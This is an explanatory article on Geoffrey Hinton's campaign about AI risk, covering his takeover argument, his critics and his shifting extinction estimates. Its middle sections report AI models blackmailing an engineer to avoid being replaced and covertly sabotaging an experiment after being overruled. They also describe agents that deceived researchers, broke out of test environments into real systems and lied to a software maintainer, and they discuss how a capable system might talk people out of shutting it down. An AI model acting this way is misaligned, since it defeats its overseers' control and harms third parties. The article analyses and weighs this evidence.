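# Geoffrey Hinton's campaign on AI risk since leaving Google

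## Who is Geoffrey Hinton and what has he campaigned for since 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. He studied experimental psychology at Cambridge, spent a year as an apprentice carpenter, and earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. His supervisor favoured the rival approach, in which programmers write knowledge and rules into the machine by hand, but Hinton thought a network of simple units could learn the same knowledge from examples.

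In 1985 Hinton, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the statistical patterns in its data. A year later he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the procedure that still trains nearly all large AI models. He did not originate the method, which Seppo Linnainmaa had described in general form in 1970 and Paul Werbos had proposed using on neural networks in 1974. Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea, and the German researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber complains that Hinton and his colleagues gave their predecessors too little credit. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the main image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet, which turned much of the field towards neural networks. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest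 prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

The prizes are a good reason to listen to him on what neural networks can learn, but a much weaker reason to trust his forecasts about governments or about machines nobody has built yet. The three Turing winners disagree with one another. Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter in October 2026 about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. LeCun did not, and he has argued that the recent security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

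In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google, where he had worked since 2013 alongside his post at the University of Toronto. He said he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google".

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence, and passes them through layers of simple units to produce an answer. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, such as changing negative totals to zero. The weights determine what the network does. They start out random, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

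Training adjusts them. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the gap as a single number, the error. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error and by how much. Finally it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

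A very simple network might have one weight that multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error falls as the weight rises. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error has dropped to 5.76. After enough repetitions the weight settles at 3, which gives the right answer.

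Large models have billions of weights, and testing a change to each one separately would take far too long. The 1986 paper mattered because backpropagation avoids this by using the chain rule of calculus to compute all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input.

Developers train a chatbot mostly to predict the next fragment of text, using an enormous quantity of writing. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. No programmer writes down the rules the model learns, and nobody can simply read them off its weights. Much of the worry about AI starts from the fact that developers choose the data and the measure of error but find out what they have made largely by testing it.

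The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, alter it, and make as many copies as the available hardware will hold. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, with or without the training code and data, the model has *open weights*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. It needs far less computing than the original training, so control of the weights matters much more than it would if every user had to start from scratch. People measure the size of a training run by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it took. Lawmakers have used figures such as 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, to decide which models a rule should cover.

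Three other terms come up constantly in the arguments about Hinton. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system might meet that definition while still doing some things badly. *Superintelligence* means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

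*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Part of the difficulty is technical. Training reduces an error that is only a stand-in for what the developers care about, so a system can score well without doing what they want. The other part is deciding whose wishes count. An aligned system could still serve someone with bad aims, which matters for several of the dangers below.

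### The dangers he names

Hinton distinguishes the harm people might do with AI from the harm AI might do on its own. Job losses don't fit well into either category, since they can happen without malice, and he treats them as a political problem.

Misuse is the most immediate danger. Hinton's usual example is that AI makes it cheaper to design new viruses, and that doing so no longer requires a very skilled molecular biologist. "It just requires one crazy guy with a grudge," he said in 2025. His opposition to open weights addresses this danger most directly, because a company cannot take back model weights once people have downloaded them. He also backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it if they spent more than $100 million on training it.

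Hinton expects AI to raise productivity and create wealth, but he thinks that without government intervention the rich will take the gains while other people lose their jobs. He has recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, as part of the remedy. He has campaigned less on job losses than on the other dangers of AI. Although he often raises the subject in interviews, none of the joint letters he is best known for signing is mainly about employment.

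Hinton objected to military AI long before he left Google. He moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s partly because he disliked military funding of AI research, and in 2017 he called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The concern applies even to weapons that work exactly as their owners intend.

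His campaign became famous for warning about *AI takeover*, an outcome in which AI systems rather than people hold lasting control over what happens. He argues that a capable system will adopt *subgoals*, intermediate aims that help with the goal someone gave it, and that gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. Most of the statements he has signed address this danger, including those on extinction and superintelligence. His calls for more safety research and for cooperation between the United States and China also address it. He opposed OpenAI's restructuring for a related reason, because he wanted a non-profit with a safety mission to keep control of a company trying to build AGI.

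Distinguishing the dangers matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Securing a model's weights keeps them from terrorists, but does nothing if the company's own system is the problem. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect the labour market. Some proposals do cover more than one danger. The October 2026 letter concerned models that could carry out cyberattacks, which criminals could misuse, and Reuters also linked it to incidents in which models had themselves got past poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. The signatories wanted developers to keep advanced models isolated from external networks at first, under independent oversight. This would help whether the threat came from a criminal or from the model itself. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents.

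### How he campaigns

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and an adviser to research institutes there. He holds no public office and has no authority over companies or government ministries. His influence comes from his fame, because editors want his name on the front page and organisers want it at the top of open letters.

Hinton campaigns most often through interviews, which range well beyond computing. In June 2026 he told Callaway, in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a Scientific American interview, that American science was in a "dire state" and that Donald Trump was to blame. He argued that revolutionary ideas typically come from graduate students in strong university groups, and that the administration was attacking the universities and making it harder for foreign students to come. In October, in an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, he warned of a fascist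 drift in Silicon Valley and of the end of American democracy if Trump won the midterm elections, as Alpañés reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026). Such remarks probably reduced his influence with the US government, which is best placed to regulate the leading American laboratories, though it is hard to say how much influence he would have had there anyway.

He is not always hostile to the companies. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he was pleased Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was warning about the dangers of its own technology. In the same interview he described AI systems as "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

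Signing letters and endorsing other people's work takes Hinton less time and lends that work his reputation. Around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed the October letter, and the news reports led with Hinton and Bengio. He also talks directly to politicians and lectures at universities and public events, such as the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. His most prominent such occasion so far was on 13 November 2026, when the leaders of the 27 European Union countries met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI. They invited Hinton and one other outsider, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, to brief them.

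The Dublin meeting also suggests that this kind of influence has limits. Hinton had the leaders' attention for part of a day, and many people in the room wanted more AI, sooner. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, described an agenda that put competitiveness first, with funding and red tape ahead of guardrails, and a stalled plan for seven huge data centres as the main source of frustration. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) also presented the discussion as being about how to build a European industry while developing the technology responsibly. A month earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

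### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2026

Hinton has opposed open weights and military AI in many interviews. Neither position has a single date, so neither has a separate entry here.

- **May 2023:** announces his departure from Google.
- **May 2023:** signs the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **October 2023:** publishes a paper on managing AI risks with Bengio and others; a later version appears in the journal *Science* in May 2024.
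- **May 2024:** tells the BBC that Britain will need a universal basic income.
- **June 2024:** endorses a letter in which current and former staff of AI companies ask for the right to warn the public about risks.
- **August 2024:** co-signs a letter supporting SB 1047 with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.
- **December 2024:** speaks about AI's dangers at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm.
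- **December 2024:** raises his public estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.
- **December 2024:** backs the youth advocacy group Encode in its legal effort to stop OpenAI's restructuring.
- **April 2025:** signs an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring.
- **July 2025:** argues in Shanghai for international cooperation on preventing AI takeover.
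- **August 2025:** proposes, at a conference in Las Vegas, that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI.
- **September 2025:** signs a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI.
- **October 2025:** signs a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- **June 2026:** criticises the Trump administration's treatment of science in Scientific American.
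- **13 October 2026:** signs the letter calling for an international body on AI containment and incident reporting.
- **20 October 2026:** appears at the Starmus festival in Tenerife; El País publishes its interview the next day.
- **13 November 2026:** joins the EU leaders' discussion of AI in Dublin.
- **20 November 2026:** warns of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview that Channel 4 News publishes.

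## Why does Hinton think AI could take control from people?

In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that other people had recognised the risk that AI might take control twenty years earlier, and that he had grasped it only in the last few years. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the central step in the argument, about subgoals, long before ChatGPT existed. Hinton added a reason to expect machines to overtake people soon, based on his research on hardware.

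He tends to give the argument in pieces, often with an animal or a child attached. Assembled, it has four premises:

1. Digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can, so they will probably become much more capable than people.
2. A system that pursues a goal will form subgoals, and staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal.
3. A system much more capable than people could persuade them not to switch it off.
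4. Less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones.

If all four premises hold, people keep control only as long as the systems don't try to take it. Hinton thinks a takeover is possible but by no means certain, and he said the 10 to 20% chance of extinction he gave in that interview was a gut estimate. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, because a highly intelligent system that never seeks control is dangerous only if people misuse it.

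### Copies that learn together

An engineer can copy a file of weights to a thousand machines and get the same behaviour from each. As Hinton points out in his summary in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), this works only because the chips do exactly what their designers specified, which takes a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, he considered giving up that exactness. Cheap analog hardware could do the arithmetic with very little power, as a brain does, and each piece could behave slightly differently.

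Backpropagation works poorly on such hardware because it requires an exact description of the calculation it is correcting. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on fake data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake data.

The drawback is that the weights would work only on the device that learned them. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*. He explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the abstract of a talk, that the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger device can learn by imitating the older one's outputs, but this is slow, much as human education is. Brains are mortal in this sense. A perfect list of a dead professor's connection strengths would be useless to other people, because their neurons don't work or connect in quite the same way.

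Hinton became worried about digital computers while looking for a cheaper alternative. Identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then average their weights. Suppose a weight starts at 2.4 in every copy. If training raises it to 2.5 in one copy and leaves it unchanged in another, averaging sets it to 2.45 in both, so each copy learns a little from data it wasn't trained on.

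For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, one full exchange comes to:

10^12 weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

Hinton estimates that a spoken sentence carries "maybe 100 bits" of information. That is a fair guess, because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, and a twenty-word sentence has about a hundred letters. One exchange between copies of a model moves as much information as 160 billion sentences. At ten bits a second, Hinton's figure for conversation, a person would need about 50,000 years to convey that much, while a single data-centre link running at 400 gigabits a second would take 40 seconds.

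Hinton's figures vary. In the podcast he said digital systems were billions of times better at sharing information, but the figure in the abstract of a lecture he gave the same month, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, is "millions of times". In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated about one bit per weight, which makes the exchange sixteen times smaller.

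A bigger problem with the comparison is that the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. Much of what the copies exchange is redundant, and engineers can compress it heavily. A sentence conveys more than its hundred bits suggest because the listener already knows so much, and a book can teach millions of people at once. Companies also usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the sharing Hinton describes happens mainly in training, not while the copies are talking to customers. Still, even if the comparison overstates the machines' advantage by a factor of a million, that advantage would be 160,000 to one.

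The same property makes digital systems hard to destroy, because new hardware can run them as long as somebody has stored the weights. We can't infer from this what a more capable system would do, and Hinton conceded in 2025 that training on human data might keep AI from getting much smarter than humans. He guessed then that superintelligence would take 10 to 20 years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that by November 2026, when he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he thought it was closer than he had ever believed.

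### From an airport to a takeover

Hinton argues that AI can form subgoals without special programming, because they follow from its goal and some knowledge of the world. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he gave the example of someone in Britain who wants to reach North America and so will want to get to an airport. The same month, he told an audience in Shanghai that agents "will want to do two things": survive and achieve the goals people assign them (Jin and Qian, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks*, 2025).

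Stuart Russell often explains why a machine with a goal would try to keep itself running by using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that only maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

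The robot's designers could subtract a penalty for touching the switch, and any penalty above 0.1 would make leaving it alone the better choice. But the robot might instead lock the door or mislead the person who would have pressed the switch, so the designers have to anticipate those actions too. A reader's view of premise 2 depends largely on how confident they are that designers can do this.

The toy example is not enough to prove Hinton's claim. Today's language models learn from human writing and from feedback, and they may not pursue any single fixed score. Gaining control is also unnecessary for a task as small as fetching coffee. It makes sense only when the goal is large and long-lasting and the system is capable enough to avoid being stopped.

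Hinton's recent examples involve large goals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes one in which an AI is told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. Hinton said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. This is a significant concession, since it means greater intelligence removes one kind of danger. The remaining danger is that a system understands its instructions and takes over anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done".

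### The blackmail tests

Hinton often cites an experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic published the full version in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Nolan (2025) described the best-known scenario in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The model read a fictional company's emails, which showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair.

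Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most of the models cancelled an emergency alert, leading to an executive's death.

The blackmail test was contrived too. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. When Hinton retold the story on One Decision, he emphasised that the AI "came up with that plan", which was true, but he left out how few plans it had to choose from. The high rates measure what these models did when failure was the only alternative to harm, and don't show how often a model would face that choice.

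Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail also fits premise 2 rather badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared Claude for using software tools on its own. They think the model treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction tend to. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

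They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, yet this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Much of the original behaviour was therefore probably imitation of fiction. The 2025 researchers had written that the models "calculated it as the optimal path". Both explanations could be partly right, because a model imitating a character in a thriller might also imitate the character's calculations. But a habit learned from stories should be easier to train away than a conclusion any competent planner would reach.

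Anthropic seems to have trained its models not to blackmail people. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped doing so in the company's tests. How reassuring this is depends on the training method. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the tests, and its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

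They warn that training on near-copies of a test can stop the bad behavior being tested while hiding the underlying problem. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Newer simulations give a more mixed picture. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models separately in a fictional AI laboratory, 20 times each. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader had overruled the objection.

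Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of those it concealed what it had done. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes intervened without permission and told the team.

The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce trouble and had tuned this one partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result can't be used to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

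The experiment shows a model overriding the people in charge and hiding it. But Gemini apparently did this because it objected to this particular experiment, and it did not try to gain power. Lynch and colleagues also caution that the models' written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, real cases emerged that supported Hinton's side of the argument. He cites one from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' task was to exploit a software flaw. According to Hinton, in remarks reported by Ma, they also worked out how to collaborate and deceived the human researchers about what they had done.

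OpenAI then began publishing reports on such cases. One of the first six involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. An agent might discard an instruction like that merely because it was slowing the job down, although the phrase sounds like a bid for freedom. The company disclosed four more cases in October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

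Anthropic reported similar trouble in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes milder episodes on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

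The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

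Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto, described one of the runs. According to Field, he said the agent put malicious code on a public site, lied to the person who maintained the software there, and invented a second user to vouch for it. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

The incidents support half of premise 2. The agents adopted harmful subgoals, including deception, because people were obstacles to an assigned task. Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security had failed and that the models had shown two faults, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

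The evidence for the other half, that agents will seek to survive and gain lasting control, is much weaker, because these agents were trying to finish a job. Better evidence of an independent motive would be a model that pursued the same aim across many unrelated tasks, when the aim didn't help with the task and nothing in the set-up suggested it. Hinton could fairly answer that by the time anybody observes this in a very capable system, it may be too late for the evidence to matter.

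### Why not just turn it off?

When a One Decision host asked why people couldn't just switch AI off, Hinton called it the obvious sensible question. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had suggested having a big button to do this. Hinton thinks a system more intelligent than people could talk whoever guards the button out of pressing it, and might also be able to interfere with whatever the button controls.

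He compares the first problem to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which he thinks Donald Trump brought about just by talking to people. In 2023 he said the machines would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Hinton said in 2025 that AI was already about as persuasive as a person. Even if he is right, winning an argument with a member of the public is easier than getting a trained operator to ignore a shutdown order. A company could forbid the people who control the switch from talking to the system, or require a second person's agreement to keep it running. These precautions would make premise 3 much less likely to hold for a system slightly more persuasive than people, but it is hard to know whether they would do so for a vastly more persuasive one.

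In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was working as an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic and came to believe that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and technical barriers stopped it from contacting outsiders. It then gave a worried employee the evidence and helped her word a message, which she posted to researchers at other companies.

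In the scenario, Claude got an employee to do what it couldn't do itself. But another AI played the employee, who was already partly inclined to act, and Claude repeatedly told her that she didn't have to. The concern was also legitimate. Models seldom went outside the company themselves. In a later version of the scenario, they sent confidential material out without permission in 9 of 260 runs.

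If hospitals and banks depend on an AI system, the people in charge will hesitate to switch it off, so it may not have to persuade them to keep it running.

### The baby and its mother

Field reported that Hinton said in Toronto that there are few examples in nature of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. He compared supervising a superintelligence to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult. His usual exception is a baby, which controls its mother because evolution made its crying unbearable to her. He later drew on this example to propose giving AI maternal instincts.

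There are other cases of less capable people controlling more capable ones. Mediocre managers direct brilliant engineers, and generals obey politicians who couldn't plan a battle. The managers and politicians keep control through laws, salaries and the power to replace people. Hinton gives a similar example, in which a dim chief executive has a very clever assistant who makes all his ideas work, and the arrangement goes well until she wonders why the company needs him.

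He would reply that the clever people in these examples are only slightly cleverer than their bosses, and that each engineer needs the company. That's reasonable, but it also shows how little premise 4 can prove. Animals and people evolved to look after themselves, and nobody designed them to take orders, so they may be a poor guide to machines that companies build to do so. The premise gives a reason to doubt that control will come easily, but it is far from showing that control will fail.

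### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, thinks the argument confuses intelligence with a desire for power. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that social animals such as chimpanzees and humans evolved the urge to dominate because rank helped them survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve this way, so they will have the drives their designers give them, and LeCun expects designers to make them obedient.

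Hinton accepts part of this. In the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), he said that digital intelligence should be less susceptible to religion and wars than people are, because it is immortal and didn't evolve. He also agrees that intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He said in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, so people shouldn't assume that an intelligent machine will be kind. His argument also doesn't require a drive to dominate, since the coffee robot disables the switch without having one.

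LeCun is right that machines need not inherit the human desire for power, and Hinton can accept this without giving up premise 2. The two disagree instead about whether developers can make a highly capable system reliably obedient. Hinton doubts that it is enough to reward a model for answers people like, as developers do now.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports each of them. The fall in blackmail suggests that developers can change a model's behavior once they understand what is wrong. LeCun attributes the recent security incidents mostly to bad engineering, and a misconfigured test does explain how Claude reached the internet in the four cases Anthropic found. But misconfiguration doesn't explain the British incident, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model still took actions nobody had authorized.

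The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, called fear of AI exaggerated and said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear were stoking it. Some AI companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't refute Hinton's premises.

### Understanding and experience

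Other critics think the worry is premature because language models don't understand anything. The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system trained only on text learns which words go together but has no access to what the words refer to. Noam Chomsky has dismissed the models in similar terms. Hinton addressed the question in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a talk to computational linguists in July 2023.

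Hinton replies that these critics have the wrong idea of understanding. In his account, a network represents each word as a large set of active features, such as "animate" for "cat", and adjusts each word's features in response to the other words in the sentence until they all fit together. His example is "She scrummed him with the frying pan." Nobody has seen the verb before, but most people guess at once that she hit him.

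His evidence that machines work this way goes back to a tiny language model he built in 1985. It learned features for words by predicting the next word, and could complete sentences it hadn't been trained on. He also often says that he once asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, at a time when it couldn't search the web. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy.

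One good answer doesn't prove much, since the comparison may have been in the training data. The 1985 model is better evidence that networks do more than store phrases, though it doesn't show whether text alone can connect words to the world. That question hardly matters to the takeover argument, because a chess program can beat every human player whether or not it understands chess in Bender's sense. Evidence that models can't plan or adapt in the real world would help the sceptics, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that they can.

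Hinton goes further than most of his allies in saying that current chatbots already have subjective experience. He asks people to imagine a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points to one side of an object in front of it. When told about the prism, it replies that the object is straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of seeing it to one side. Hinton says the chatbot is using the words exactly as people do. He thinks people who report an experience are describing how the world would have to be for their senses to be accurate, and he rejects the idea that the experience takes place in an inner theatre.

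Many philosophers would reject that last step. The chatbot was trained on many human descriptions of illusions, so it could produce the right sentence whether or not it felt anything. The prism example shows that a machine can detect and report an error in its perception. Someone would conclude from this that the machine has experiences only if they already accepted that experience involves nothing more.

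Hinton has also been inconsistent on the related question of consciousness. In June 2025 he was "ambivalent" about whether machines have the same consciousness as people. A month later, in Shanghai, he said that multimodal chatbots, which handle images as well as text, "are already conscious" (Zhang, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai*).

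None of the four premises depends on AI having an inner life, since a system without one could still form subgoals and resist being switched off. Hinton probably loses some listeners by raising the subject. An inner life could matter indirectly to premise 3, because people who believe a machine has feelings may be easier to talk out of turning it off.

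## How likely does Hinton think extinction is, and how far can the number be trusted?

Hinton said on BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years, and newspapers usually report this estimate. He has also given the same range for other events and other periods, and in June 2024 he said his own estimate was above 50%. People in the field call such a number a *p(doom)*, the probability someone puts on AI causing extinction or a similar disaster.

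| Date and occasion | Event | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024, earlier remarks | A catastrophic outcome for humanity | 10% | Not stated |
| May 2024, BBC Newsnight | People have to deal with an AI that is trying to take over | About 50% | 5 to 20 years |
| June 2024, talk to METR | The "existential threat", his own view | Over 50% | Not stated |
| June 2024, same talk | The same, counting other people's views | 10 to 20% | Not stated |
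| December 2024, BBC Today | Extinction | 10 to 20% | 30 years |
| April 2025, CBS | AI takes over | 10 to 20% | Not stated |
| June 2025, podcast | Extinction | 10 to 20% | Not stated |
| July 2025, AI for Good summit | AI kills everyone | About 20% | 20 years |
| August 2025, Fortune (reissued March 2026) | Extinction after superintelligence arrives | 10 to 20% | Not stated |
| June 2026, Fortune | Extinction | 10 to 20% | 30 years |
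| November 2026, Channel 4 News | AI exterminates mankind | "A significant chance" | Not stated |

The BBC figure was hardly a rise from Hinton's earlier 10%, but it made news because it looked like one. He had already given 10 to 20% in June to METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. When the BBC asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance, he began his answer with "Not really".

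### The event and the period

In the CBS interview, TechSpot reported, Hinton agreed with Elon Musk that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over, and called it "just a wild guess". A takeover could leave everyone alive, and forecasters who separate takeover from human deaths can give very different numbers for the two. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46%. Both estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues against building superintelligence.

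The periods don't fit together either. At the AI for Good summit the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, suggested a figure of 20% in twenty years. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton replied "More or less, yes" and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". If the risk were the same every year, a 20% chance over twenty years would imply this over thirty:

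1 − 0.8^(30/20) ≈ 28%

That is well above the range he gave the BBC. The risk surely varies from year to year, which could explain the difference, but more likely he never did the calculation.

A third version makes the estimate conditional. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, described it as the chance of extinction after someone develops superintelligence. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, such as an engineered virus, the two versions are related like this:

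chance of extinction = chance of superintelligence × chance of extinction if it arrives

Two people could agree that superintelligence, if it arrives, has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and still give overall estimates more than four times apart. Someone who is 90% sure that it will arrive within the period gets 13.5%, and someone who thinks its arrival only 20% likely gets 3%. The difference between the conditional and overall estimates matters less for Hinton, because he thinks superintelligence is very likely.

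So Hinton's number is a rough way of saying that the danger is serious and that survival is more likely than not. He rejects the extremes more firmly. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said that people who are sure everything will be fine are crazy, and that people who are sure AI will take over are equally crazy.

### How 50% becomes 10 to 20%

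Hinton told METR that he thought the risk was more than 50% but didn't say so, because other people thought it was lower. He said the 10 to 20% figure "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first half of this, which makes 50% look like his considered estimate. Most newspapers give only the 10 to 20%, so their readers don't learn that he is personally more worried than that.

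It can be sensible to publish a lower number than the one you arrive at alone. If equally informed people have looked at the same evidence and disagree with you, you have some reason to think you made a mistake. It is harder to say how much to adjust your estimate. Hinton hasn't described a formula, so what follows is an illustration and not his method.

Suppose one expert thinks extinction has even odds, a probability of 50%, and another puts the odds at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. The plain average is:

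(50% + 1%) / 2 = 25.5%

Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them together and taking the square root:

√(1/1 × 1/99) ≈ 0.10, or a probability of 0.10 / 1.10 ≈ 9%

Hinton's public range lies between these two answers. The geometric mean gives far more weight to people who are nearly certain. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%. Replacing the second expert's estimate with exactly 0.01% lowers the geometric mean to about 1% but barely changes the plain average.

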